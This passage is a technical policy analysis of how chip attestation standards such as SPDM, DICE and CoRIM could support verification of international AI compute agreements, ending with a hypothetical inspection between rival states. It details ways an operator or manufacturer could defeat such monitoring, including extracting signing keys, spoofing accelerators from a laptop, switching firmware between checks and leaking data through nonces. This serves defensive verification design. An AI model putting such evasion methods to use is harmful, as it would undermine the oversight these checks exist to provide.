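An added certificate chain still requires trust in NVIDIA, because its issuer must first know that the key is inside a genuine adapter and would normally learn this from NVIDIA's certificate. According to NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026), NVIDIA doesn't support other companies' attestation certificates for its external roots of trust, which are separate security chips.

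An outsider who wanted to replace NVIDIA's reference values would have to examine the firmware and know exactly how NVIDIA hashes it. Accepting only some of NVIDIA's values is simpler. For example, an agreement could permit a single firmware version.

Replacing the verifier is the easiest change technically, but another company's verifier may still depend on NVIDIA. Intel's service checks evidence from Intel processors itself but forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service. NVIDIA also tells customers who run Trustee, the open-source verifier, to set it up to use NVIDIA's service for GPUs. An inspecting body that wanted an independent verdict would need to find out where its verifier sends the evidence.

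Companies have begun work on a common attestation result for such mixed machines. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a July draft by employees of Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, covers virtual machines in Microsoft's cloud that combine an Intel processor with NVIDIA GPUs. It uses the IETF's EAR format, which would give relying parties a common vocabulary for both components.

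### Support from other companies

AMD also documents SPDM and CoRIM for its MA35D accelerator card. The list of measurement indices in *SPDM Attestation*, from Xilinx (now part of AMD), differs from NVIDIA's. On AMD's card, index 1 contains the version numbers of three firmware components in nine bytes, while on NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 it contains the version of the index list. Index 11 contains a firmware hash on both devices, but AMD's is for one of the firmware images on the card's second chip and NVIDIA's is for the network firmware. The same SPDM and CoRIM software could handle both devices if it had each manufacturer's list.

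Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company, documents an attestation service that issues EATs with claims about NVIDIA GPUs. The claims resemble NVIDIA's but have different names. For example, the overall result is "x-acs-overall-att-result" instead of "x-nvidia-overall-att-result". A relying party that switched between the two services would have to rewrite its policy, even though both use EAT. The claim names don't show whether Alibaba judges the GPU evidence itself or, like Intel, forwards it to NVIDIA.

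Alibaba's service shows that a Chinese company can issue verdicts on American devices in an IETF format. It isn't evidence that Chinese accelerators can produce SPDM measurements or DICE certificates. Employees of Huawei and of the British chip designer Arm helped write CoRIM, but that doesn't show that either company's chips support it. An agreement that covered Chinese accelerators would need documentation for each model as detailed as NVIDIA's list for the ConnectX-8.

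## What proposals for verifying AI agreements ask of attestation

NVIDIA's adapters and GPUs can show an inspector which firmware they run. But most proposed AI agreements would limit things such as how companies train models or which models they deploy, and a firmware hash alone doesn't reveal either.

Attestation could help inspectors count and register chips, because a chip with its own signing key can identify itself. If inspectors also know that a chip runs trustworthy firmware, they may be able to rely on the firmware's records of the chip's work. The proposals differ mainly on whether rival states could ever trust a chip enough to rely on its records.

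### Which rules states would want to check

An agreement has to specify which chips it covers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes one way to do this, using a compute threshold, the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors would have to verify all computing power above the threshold, and the agreement would list the types of chip to track.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues assess several families of agreements. They think states could already verify an agreement to pool resources toward a common goal. They rate rules on data center computations as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They also assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes that an agreement might cover, so a state must be able to show that it complies without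 revealing its models or data. Their main scheme works like this:

1. Both sides inspect the hardware in the operator's data center, and sensors then watch it for tampering.
2. As the chips work, the data center sends cryptographic commitments to the other state. A commitment is a hash of data that the operator keeps secret, here the code, inputs and results of a computation.
3. The operator later brings the data to a second data center on neutral ground, which both states have built and secured together. Hashing the data again shows whether it is the same data.
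4. The neutral data center runs the other state's tests on the data, reports only the results and deletes the data.

Harack and colleagues call the state that checks compliance the "Verifier" and the state under inspection the "Prover". In RATS, a verifier is usually software, so an agreement that used both vocabularies would have to distinguish the two meanings of "verifier".

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules on the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. For declared uses, inspectors would have to confirm that the models and outputs came from the reported code and data, and that the models have the required properties. They would also have to account for the full capacity of every known data center and rule out hidden ones. Attestation can do little to reveal hidden data centers, because inspectors receive no evidence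 from chips they don't know about.

Baker and colleagues therefore propose six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features in the chips, another uses network taps that copy the data passing between machines, and a third uses sensors that measure quantities such as power consumption. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each layer, if complete, should be able to verify compliance without the others.

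### What the chips themselves would contribute

The simplest task for a chip is to prove its identity. Harack and colleagues suggest a registry of AI chips and their owners, and in a footnote they name DICE as an existing way to give each chip a unique identifier. If inspectors updated the registry only during visits, adhesive glitter on each chip and a photograph of its pattern might be enough, without a secret key.

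A chip could also sign a fresh challenge from the other state every few seconds, leaving the operator little time to modify the chip unnoticed. A missing reply wouldn't prove tampering, though, because AI chips often break down.

The time a reply takes also limits how far away the chip can be. A signal can't travel faster than light, so

distance ≤ (speed of light × time until the reply) / 2.

For instance, if a reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 300 kilometers from the computer that sent the challenge. An operator who had copied the chip's key could reply from a different location from the chip, so the check depends on how well the key is protected.

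Checking a chip's computations requires much more. In Harack and colleagues' scheme, the chips could produce the commitments using confidential computing, which protects code and data even from the machine's operator. Both states would review the code in advance, then use remote attestation to confirm that the chips were running it. Some of NVIDIA's chips already support confidential computing, so Harack and colleagues think states could introduce this approach quickly for an important share of AI hardware.

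They are less sure that it would withstand a rival state. A state with strong cyber capabilities might find flaws in the software, and NVIDIA didn't intend the version on its Hopper chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks, so their scheme also requires inspections and continuous monitoring.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more skeptical. It names scale as the central limitation, because current confidential computing on GPUs doesn't support work spread over several GPUs, while training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands. The claim about multi-GPU support comes from an older source, which also said that NVIDIA had suggested its next generation would offer it. According to Harack and colleagues, NVIDIA has since advertised Blackwell as able to do confidential computing in large clusters at nearly full speed. If Blackwell can do this, the limit applies to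 Hopper rather than to GPUs in general, but NVIDIA's advertising doesn't show that a cluster would withstand attacks by its own operator.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also points out that some cryptography is fixed in the hardware. If that cryptography became unsafe, the owner would have to replace the chips, which could disrupt an agreement meant to last for decades.

Adding new verification features to chips would be slower still. Harack and colleagues expect that chips with a new feature would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware, and companies such as NVIDIA and Huawei might have to take part. The other state would also need to know that the feature had no hidden purpose. Nobody can image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading chip without destroying it, or prove that two chips are identical, so a state that took some chips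 apart and found no backdoor still wouldn't know whether the others had one.

Baker and colleagues see the same difficulty but keep the chips' built-in features as one of their layers, because these could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Their list of open problems includes checking whether a scanned chip matches its published design. They also want openly published designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection, and want chipmakers to adopt them. They expect that operators could get around both the chips' own features and any added devices until there is substantial progress on such problems.

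### The case for building on existing standards

Fernando Ruiloba Portilla surveyed 84 standards and specifications for *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (2025), a study mentored by Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Ruiloba Portilla argues that advanced AI chips already have much of the necessary functionality, and that using it need not compromise users' privacy or introduce backdoors. The larger problem is that each manufacturer still has its own way of attesting. A government could require one manufacturer's procedure, but this might lock its industry into that manufacturer's products.

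Common standards would avoid this choice. Ruiloba Portilla writes that the standards RFC 9334 and EAT could support attestation across manufacturers, and considers the IETF a natural place to combine attestation with secure data transfer and activity logs. Of the 17 attestation protocols in the survey, 16 received the highest rating for relevance.

The survey also found gaps:

- Only 12 of the 84 documents belong to the category for GPUs, compared with 19 for ordinary processors.
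- None defines a tamper-evident log of a server's activity, or a format for commitments to such a log.
- None specifies how to choose a random sample of past computations, run them again and decide whether the results are good enough.

Few standards are specific to GPUs, but another 47 documents apply to any type of chip, including SPDM, EAT and RFC 9334, and NVIDIA already uses SPDM and EAT for its GPUs. The numbers therefore don't quite support Ruiloba Portilla's view that the shortage of GPU standards is perhaps the most consequential finding, or the conclusion that training and inference (running a finished model) can't yet be verified. The missing log format is the more serious gap for an AI agreement, because a log would connect a chip's firmware to the models it ran.

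The ratings are also rough. Ruiloba Portilla used AI tools to find and rate the documents and had a person check the output. In the appendix, the note beside SPDM seems to belong to a different row, because it describes a technology for isolating virtual machines. The search could have missed relevant documents too.

Some companies want to develop the tools before governments ask for them. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes its own work and that of the startup Lucid Computing. Lucid's research arm aims to give states the option of verifiable coordination before they need it, and lists open standards, experiments and real-world deployment among its methods. It runs a testbed of servers with NVIDIA H100 chips, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures.

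This is an argument for open standards in general, as Amodo's article doesn't mention RATS, DICE or SPDM. Amodo gives three examples of claims that states might want to check:

- A set of chips is used only for inference, not for training.
- The model on those chips is one that has passed certain tests.
- A training run follows agreed code and uses agreed data.

Amodo says it needs guidance from companies and governments on which claims matter most. Until they decide, a standards group can write general rules for signing and labeling a claim about a computation, but it can't know which claims to require.

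Harack and colleagues also want states to support interoperable verification standards. They prefer open development, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, because even the United States and China might overlook something if they worked alone or only with each other.

### The case for added equipment

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that two rival states will ever trust the same chip, because hardware attestation requires trust in the supply chain. A commercial manufacturer is unlikely to convince a foreign government that it can resist every state's intelligence services, including those of its home country.

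Cankaya also cites evidence that inspecting chips won't solve the problem. Researchers have made a hardware trojan by changing only how the manufacturer treats the silicon. The trojan adds no circuits, leaves the layout unchanged and is almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

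In Cankaya's design, each state therefore trusts only its own chips:

1. A tap on the link between a group of AI servers and the outside world hashes the traffic in batches and sends the hashes to the inspecting state. The operator receives the same hashes and recomputes them, to check that the tap sends nothing else.
2. The operator keeps the original traffic and can write a manifest, which lists what each range of hashes represents.
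3. The inspecting state picks hashes at random. The operator must feed the matching traffic into an isolated group of computers in its own data center.
4. At least three computers, one from each state and one from a third party, check the traffic against the hashes. They then rerun the computation and test whether it followed the agreed rules.
5. The result leaves the building only if all the computers agree.

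The two states need to jointly inspect only simple parts that contain no logic, such as optical splitters, which copy a signal. The simplest splitter is two glass fibers fused together, which both sides can examine under a microscope. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies the same principle to the taps, and uses processors that are not mutually trusted to check each hash.

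Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspecting state checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If only 0.1% are false, it takes about 3,000 checks to have the same chance. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data center, but this calculation assumes that checking a false record always exposes it.

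The main advantage of added equipment is that it could work with chips already installed. Cankaya wants a system that states could deploy in weeks or months, for less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and deploy some added devices in as little as several months of focused work. They also cite calculations by Scher and Thiergart (2024), which indicate that inference needs very little outside traffic, so a tap at the edge of a group of chips might be able to handle it.

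But much of the system doesn't exist yet. Amodo is building a pilot with taps on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Nobody has built one important component, a filter with its logic fixed in hardware, which would remove hidden messages from network traffic. Training is also harder to monitor than inference because the chips exchange far more data, so the taps would have to surround a much larger group of chips or work on much faster links.

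A tap also can't detect a secret computation whose results leave by another route, such as radio signals or the power line. Cankaya proposes filling the servers' memory with random data from time to time, comparing their activity with their capacity, and using filters and jamming to keep hidden channels below a few kilobits per second. These measures require guards and sensors around the servers. An attestation scheme needs them too, because a state with undisturbed access to a chip could try to extract its key.

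Harack and colleagues suggest running the two approaches at once, with separate roots of trust. An operator who had extracted the keys from its accelerators would then still have to defeat the taps.

### What the added equipment would need from a common format

Avoiding trust in the accelerators doesn't avoid the need for a common format. The two states would have to agree on several kinds of record:

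| Record | What the states would have to fix |
|---|---|
| Hashes from the taps | The hash function and how much traffic goes into each hash |
| Manifest | How to state which hashes belong to which file or request |
| Data for rerunning a computation | How to describe the hardware model, the exact model weights, the division of work among chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step |
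| Result | Exactly what the auditing computers may disclose |
| Error reports | How many mismatches to tolerate and how to investigate them |

The batch size is the number of requests that a chip processes together. It can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and because computers round decimal numbers, a different order can change the last digits of the result. According to Cankaya, the auditing computers can reproduce an output bit for bit, even on a different type of hardware, if they know all the details in the third row. Of these details, only the batch size changes from moment to moment during inference.

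Some of these details resemble the contents of attestation evidence, but the inspecting state doesn't have to trust them, because the rerun will probably produce a different output if the operator declares the wrong software. A technical fault could also produce a mismatch, in which case a signed firmware measurement from the accelerator might help investigators find the cause.

Existing formats cover only part of the table. The IETF's CMW envelope could label the records, and its EAR format can state a verdict. But neither describes a range of network traffic or the batch size of a computation, and Ruiloba Portilla found no standard for such records.

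The flexibility of the IETF formats would also be a security risk, because a malicious auditing computer could use any free choice in its output to leak secrets. For example, it could include an optional field to mean 1 and omit it to mean 0. Cankaya's taps don't send timestamps, because the last digits could carry hidden data, but an EAR verdict includes its time of issue. The states would need a profile that left the computers no choice about any byte of the result, which would also let computers from three different sources produce identical output.

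### Binding an AI agent's record to its platform

A small experiment on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) has tested the opposite approach, in which attestation supports the operator's own records. An agent's software can keep a signed log of the agent's actions and who authorized them. But if the operator has secretly replaced the model, the software may sign a false log.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, linked such a log to a TPM quote, a signed statement of the measurements in the TPM's registers. The TPM was a software emulator on a single workstation, and one register held a digest standing in for the model. Sokolov hashed the outcome in the agent's record, combined the hash with a fresh nonce and had the emulator include both in the signed quote. A simple program then checked the signature, the nonce and the registers.

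| Case | What Sokolov presented | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | A fresh quote from the platform in its expected state | "Attested" |
| B | A quote after adding a different digest to the model's register, as if someone had swapped the model | "Contested": the signature is valid, but the registers don't match |
| C | The quote from case A in reply to a new nonce | "Expired" |
| Binding | A forged outcome with the quote from case A | Rejected, because the quote doesn't fit the outcome |

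In case B, the agent's log still looks correct, and the change shows only in the quote. An inspecting body could use such a link to check whether the agreement allows the model behind a recorded action.

The binding protects the record only after the TPM has signed it. A TPM signs whatever value the software supplies, so malicious software could invent an outcome and request a valid quote for it. The inspecting body would therefore need measurements of the agent's software as well as the model. Even if the software works as intended, the quote only links the outcome to the platform state. Rerunning the model to get the same output would also require details such as the state of its random number generator.

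Sokolov describes the experiment as a demonstration of feasibility and lists its limits. The agent's record was synthetic, and nobody measured a real model file. The checking program didn't use CoRIM reference values or produce a verdict in a standard format. Sokolov provisionally translates the IETF's "affirming" tier as "attested" and its "warning" and "contraindicated" tiers as "contested". "Expired" has no equivalent tier because it describes the age of the evidence or its supporting documents.

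The most important omission for an inspection is the endorsement chain. The program accepted case A even though the quote came from an emulator, so an operator could have obtained the same "attested" verdict without owning a TPM.

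## Testing the standards on an inspection between rival states

In this hypothetical case, state B runs a data center with 10,000 accelerators from Acme, a company in state A. An agreement between the two states allows these accelerators to run only version 5.2 of Acme's firmware, which disables the fast links between the chips and so makes it hard to train a large model on them.

State A wants to know whether State B has changed the firmware. B wants to show that it hasn't, without revealing its secrets or relying on assurances from a company that A's government can give orders to. Both states have to accept the same evidence. A company that attests its own servers usually trusts itself and the manufacturer, whereas here A doesn't trust B, the operator, and B doesn't trust the manufacturer.

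### Who holds each role

The two states could run one verifier together, or each could run its own.

| Role | One joint verifier | Two national verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Each accelerator | Each accelerator |
| Endorser | Acme | Acme |
| Reference value provider | Acme | Acme |
| Verifier | One program, on a machine that both states guard | One program in each state |
| Verifier owner | A joint commission | Each state's inspection agency |
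| Relying party | Each state's treaty office | Each state's treaty office |
| Relying party owner | Each government | Each government |

With a joint verifier, a check would go like this:

1. The verifier sends a nonce for each accelerator to B's server.
2. The server passes the nonce to the accelerator and requests all its measurements, with a signature.
3. The server returns the original SPDM messages and the accelerator's certificates.
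4. The verifier checks the signatures, compares the firmware hash with the reference value and applies the commission's policy.
5. Both treaty offices receive the same signed verdict.

The format of the evidence hardly matters in this arrangement. Acme could use its own format as long as the commission's programmers knew how to read it, and they would have to settle each ambiguity only once. But both states have to trust the same machine, and either could stop the checks by withdrawing its staff or refusing a software update.

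With two national verifiers, neither state has to trust the other's software. Each receives the same signed messages and judges them for itself, but the two may interpret them differently. For example, A's programmers might read the debug flag in a DICE certificate correctly, while B's programmers follow the reversed rule in the IETF's expired draft. A would then accuse B of running a chip in debug mode, and B would sincerely deny it. Until they compared their code, neither could tell a programming mistake from a false accusation.

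The work also grows with the number of formats. If the agreement covered chips from five manufacturers, each with its own format, a joint verifier would need five pieces of software to read them. If each state ran its own verifier, the two would need ten in total, and both states' software would have to interpret every detail of all five formats the same way. With a common format, each state would need only one.

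The two states also need a nonce they both believe in, because an SPDM request has room for only one. Each could contribute a random number, N_A and N_B, and B's server could send

N = SHA-256(N_A ‖ N_B).

The result is 32 bytes long, the size of an SPDM nonce. State A knows that N is new because N depends on N_A, and State B can't choose N_B to make N match an old nonce. State B has the same assurance, so one signed reply can satisfy both states.

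### Nine needs

The verdicts below concern what the standards provide, which a particular product may not support.

| Need | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A common way to ask | Met | SPDM defines the request, the nonce and the signed reply |
| A common encoding | Partly met | Several formats exist, and each needs a profile |
| Agreed meaning for each measurement | Not met | Acme decides what each index contains |
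| Reference values that B can check for itself | Not met | CoRIM can carry Acme's hashes, but Acme doesn't have to show how it got them |
| Trust anchors both accept | Partly met | A chip can hold certificates from both states, but the states must decide whose to require |
| Algorithms both accept | Met | SPDM allows several countries' algorithms, if Acme builds them in |
| Freshness | Partly met | A nonce dates the signature, not the measurement |
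| Records that can be rechecked years later | Not met | There is no common rule on what to keep or which date counts |
| Protection of secrets | Partly met | Encryption and short verdicts hide a lot, but a chip could smuggle data out in its replies |

If the states need signatures in two algorithms, they will have to run the exchange twice. Using the same N in both runs would tie the signatures to the same check.

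Currently, the setting for the links, which is what this agreement is about, might not appear anywhere. To give measurements a shared meaning, DMTF could reserve some of its unassigned measurement indices (240 to 252) for common components. The labels in a DICE certificate are no substitute because, according to the Trusted Computing Group, whoever makes the measurement chooses the vendor, model, layer and index that describe it.

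Acme publishes the hash 9a27… as the reference value for version 5.2. To check that firmware with this hash keeps the links off and contains no back door, State B's engineers would need to read the source code, compile it and compare the hash of the result with Acme's. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code and tools always produce the same bytes. If Acme's compiler inserts the date, for instance, B gets a different hash from the same code and can't tell whether Acme's firmware was built from it. RATS, DICE and SPDM require neither access to the source code nor reproducible builds.

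Acme may not want to hand its source code to a foreign government. Ruiloba Portilla describes a compromise in which trusted software, possibly an AI agent, reviews the code inside a protected environment and reveals only its conclusion. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two states could produce the reference values themselves by simulating a compliant boot in such an environment. Both ideas depend on a protected environment that both states trust, which is close to the problem they are meant to solve. Full disclosure may harm Acme less than it fears, since Baker and colleagues note that thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the design of leading AI chips.

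**Trust anchors.** Birkholz and colleagues explain that the data stored with a trust anchor can limit the subjects on which the anchor's owner counts as an authority. B could therefore accept Acme's word that a chip is genuine but not that a firmware version is acceptable. A could limit its trust in B's certificates in the same way.

**Freshness.** The combined nonce rules out old signatures, but the accelerator may have measured its firmware weeks earlier. B could also switch firmware between checks. If the commission checks once an hour and a restart takes ten minutes, B could restart into forbidden firmware, run it for 40 minutes and restart into the permitted firmware in time for the next check.

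The standards offer some help with this. The Trusted Computing Group recommends that evidence state the period in which a change could have gone unnoticed. In SPDM, a signed reply can report whether any measurement changed during a series of requests, but a device may also say that it doesn't look for such changes. For an agreement that requires certain firmware to be present all the time, Baker and colleagues consider stronger measures:

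- checks at random times that demand a very quick reply,
- a counter in the chip that advances whenever it runs without properly signed firmware, and
- electricity meters that show whether the chip has been running continuously.

The first may be impossible if the data center has no outside connection for security reasons, and the second needs new hardware.

**Old records.** If a dispute in 2035 depended on a check from 2027, the states would need the original messages, the certificates, the reference values, the policy and probably the verifier's software. Even then, a verifier could reach the wrong answer. According to Thaler and colleagues, the procedure in the CoRIM draft checks whether the endorser's signature is valid at the time of appraisal. If Acme's signature on the reference values expired in 2030, a verifier in 2035 would discard them and no longer recognize the permitted firmware.

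Somebody who extracts an accelerator's key in 2034 can sign evidence that appears to date from 2027, so checking that the signature was valid in 2027 isn't enough. The two states could guard against this by exchanging a hash of every record on the day of the check, because a record forged later wouldn't match the hash the other side already held. This would work even if the signature algorithm had become unsafe by 2035, as long as the hash function hadn't.

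Birkholz and colleagues expect messages to be protected end to end, so that a server relaying evidence can't read it. A verdict reveals less than the evidence, but they warn that somebody who knows which values pass can still infer a device's state from it. If only one firmware version is permitted, everyone who sees a favorable verdict learns which version B runs, and therefore which known flaws to try.

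They also mention Direct Anonymous Attestation, which lets a device prove that it belongs to a large group without revealing which member it is. This would hide the identities of B's accelerators but make them harder to count, because one chip might produce the attestations for several.

B also has reason to worry that Acme, which designed the chips, could have them leak data through the inspection itself. Every signed SPDM reply contains a 32-byte nonce that the accelerator chooses, and a hidden function could put part of B's data there in place of a random number. If 10,000 accelerators each replied once an hour, they could leak 7.7 megabytes a day. That is very little compared with a large AI model, but a 32-byte encryption key would fit in a single reply. B couldn't remove the nonce without invalidating the signature.

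A reply can also carry up to about 1,024 bytes of extra vendor data, which a profile could forbid. The safest way to handle the nonce is to keep the full replies in a room that both states guard and let only a short verdict out. This favors the joint verifier. If A insisted on using its own verifier, it could place that machine in such a room, where A's staff would protect the machine and B's staff would control what left the room.

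### When one state controls the manufacturer

Acme can use its root key to certify any key as an accelerator's. A's government could order Acme to create a key pair on a laptop and issue the usual certificates for it. The laptop could then sign evidence for an accelerator that doesn't exist, and both verifiers would accept the signature as genuine.

A could use the laptop to fabricate evidence that a chip in B's data center runs forbidden firmware, and B would find it hard to disprove. If the agreement also covered A's own data centers, A could use laptops to respond to attestation requests in place of accelerators that were running something other than what the laptops reported.

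Birkholz and colleagues consider an attacker who gets a manufacturer to endorse a key the attacker controls. Their answer is to protect the public key on its way from the device to the endorser. This helps an honest manufacturer against an intruder in its factory, but doesn't help B if the manufacturer is dishonest.

Acme might also keep copies of the keys in real accelerators. If it generates a key outside the chip, the key has to exist unencrypted somewhere in the factory. Birkholz and colleagues note that protection at this stage ranges from secure areas within a chip to a building with locked doors. Neither would stop a government that could demand the copies. A key that the chip generates itself is safer, although B would still need a reason to believe the chip keeps it secret.

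Acme signs firmware updates as well as certificates. Baker and colleagues list this power among the problems that an untrusted chip designer creates, and think that states would need a secure way to revoke keys. But B would not want to leave revocation to Acme alone. If it did, A's government could have Acme revoke the certificates of all 10,000 accelerators overnight, and a compliant data center would fail its next inspection.

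### When the operator holds the chips

State A has the opposite problem. B's engineers can take an accelerator to a laboratory, work on it for months and put it back. If they manage to copy its signing key, they can use a laptop to answer attestation requests meant for the accelerator while the accelerator runs other firmware.

RATS, DICE and SPDM all depend on physical protection that they don't supply. Birkholz and colleagues present key protection as a requirement for whoever builds the devices and runs the factories. DMTF acknowledges that SPDM's security depends on identities that are hard to copy, but leaves key creation to manufacturers. Ruiloba Portilla points out that commercial products usually aren't designed to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware.

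Researchers have published methods for extracting attestation keys from commercial chips. Baker and colleagues describe several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets got around the hardware security of leading companies. A state could spend far more and would have no reason to publish its success.

A hardware flaw usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 per GPU to illustrate the cost of replacement. At that price, replacing the accelerators in B's data center would cost $300 million, and the new ones might have flaws of their own.

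The damage from one stolen key depends on how many accelerators share it. DMTF strongly recommends a different key for every device but doesn't require it, and Thaler and colleagues leave open whether an endorsed key belongs to one device or to a whole class. If Acme used one key for the entire model, B would have to break into only one accelerator. With separate keys, B would have to break into all 10,000 to free the whole data center, unless it found a flaw that exposed every key.

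### Four remedies

**Joint endorsers.** When the accelerators arrive, B's engineers could challenge each one, read its public key and install a certificate from B in a spare slot. Both verifiers would then require certificates from both Acme and B. Acting alone, neither Acme nor B could pass off a laptop as an accelerator, because the laptop would lack the other's certificate. Both certificate chains normally end in the same key, so one signature from the accelerator is enough.

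SPDM permits generic certificate chains in the spare slots and sets almost no requirements for their contents, so the states would have to specify what B's certificate must contain. B would also have to visit A's data centers to certify any accelerators there. Joint endorsement doesn't help if Acme has a copy of an accelerator's key. SPDM allows a device to create a new key pair on request, so B could ask for one after delivery, but B would still have to trust that Acme hadn't rigged the way the chip creates keys. Joint endorsement also doesn't stop B from extracting a key that both sides have certified.

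**Trusting only listed devices.** If the commission registered the keys of all 10,000 accelerators, Acme could not add a false device later. If only 9,990 replied, the commission would also know that ten were broken, missing or silent, and could ask which.

The commission should record the hardware identity key rather than a hash of the certificate chain. DMTF warns that some devices add random data when they sign their own certificates, so the hash can change at every restart. DMTF also recommends a label that shows which certificate identifies the hardware, and an agreement could make that label compulsory. But a list of these keys can't show whether a reply came from the accelerator or from a laptop that holds the accelerator's key.

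**Sampling and inspection of chips.** Inspectors could open a random sample of accelerators. If B has altered 1% of the 10,000 accelerators, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including an altered one, much the same odds as for Cankaya's random checks of records. If B has altered only ten, the chance falls to about 26%. Sampling therefore works best against violations that need many chips, such as a large training run. Opening a chip this way destroys it, so a sample of 300 would cost $9 million at $30,000 per accelerator. Inspectors would also find an alteration only if it leaves a trace, which copying a key may not.

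B could also open accelerators to look for hidden functions. Baker and colleagues point out that B must check both that the chip matches Acme's design and that the design is harmless. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but a laboratory could save time by opening many copies and examining a different layer in each. It might also have to read the first firmware directly from the chip's memory, because malicious firmware could falsify any report of its own contents. Baker and colleagues cite research suggesting that a limited inspection of this kind may reveal even analog trojans. Cankaya is less hopeful, given the trojan that leaves a chip's layout unchanged.

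**Control of the site.** If B's engineers are never alone with the accelerators, they have little opportunity to extract a key. The states could use guards, seals and cameras to detect tampering. B would worry about spying, but Baker and colleagues note that host states have dealt with this in nuclear inspections for decades by having their staff accompany the inspectors at all times.

Site control is the only one of the four remedies that provides the physical protection the standards depend on. It is also the most intrusive, and it has to begin early. If B has had the accelerators to itself for a year, new cameras can't show what happened during that year. Ideally, the two states would watch the accelerators from the factory to the data center, which would also let B see how Acme handles the keys.

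A workable arrangement would probably use joint endorsement and a device list to protect against false accelerators, and site control to protect against stolen keys. Sampling would then check the guards and cameras.

### What a treaty profile would have to fix

The two states can close many of the gaps without inventing anything new, by making decisions that they could record in a profile attached to their agreement.

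| Item | What to fix | Who could write it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The device models, and which components of each must report | The two states |
| Request | The SPDM version; always all blocks, current values and a signature | DMTF or the Open Compute Project |
| Freshness | How to combine the nonces, how often to ask and how old a measurement may be | The two states |
| Encoding | One EAT profile, with the original SPDM messages attached | The IETF or the Open Compute Project |
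| Meaning | A fixed index for each component, with debug status and the link setting compulsory | DMTF |
| Digests | Exactly which bytes to hash | The Trusted Computing Group, with details from each manufacturer |
| Reference values | The CoRIM version, exact hashes, both states' signatures, access to source code and reproducible builds | The IETF for the format, the two states for the rest |
| Keys | A different key in every chip, created inside the chip | DMTF and the Trusted Computing Group |
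| Endorsers and trust anchors | Whose certificates to require, for which claims, and who may revoke them | The two states |
| Algorithms | The signature and hash algorithms, and when to replace them | The two states, from DMTF's list |
| Records | What to keep, which date counts and when to exchange hashes | The IETF for the format, the two states for the rules |
| Secrets | Who may read the evidence, and every field of the verdict | The two states, with an IETF profile |
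| Physical protection | Access to the site, cameras, seals and the size of samples | The two states |
| Failures | How long an accelerator may stay silent, and who investigates a mismatch | The two states |

The profile's item on keys should also require public-key signatures and exclude the secret keys that RATS lets a verifier share with devices. Shared keys are harmless inside a company, but if A's verifier held one, A could forge the accelerator's evidence, and nobody could prove which of the two had signed it.

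The industry bodies could write the technical items without taking a position on the agreement, since a company that uses accelerators from several manufacturers would also benefit from fixed indices and a single encoding. These bodies are unlikely to write the rules for judging evidence, which the IETF's working group and DMTF both leave to others.

The profile should include test files that pair samples of signed evidence with the correct interpretation of each. One sample could come from an accelerator in debug mode and another from one with a pending update. Each state would run its own verifier on these files before the first inspection and after every software change, so that programmers could find differences between the verifiers before they caused a diplomatic dispute.

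The states would also need a quick way to amend the profile. If Acme discovers a serious flaw in version 5.2, B will want to install version 5.3 within days, but the update would put B in violation until both states have examined and signed the new hash. The commission could approve urgent updates provisionally and set a deadline for the full review. The deadline would have to be short, because both states would be relying on Acme's word about the new firmware until the review was finished.
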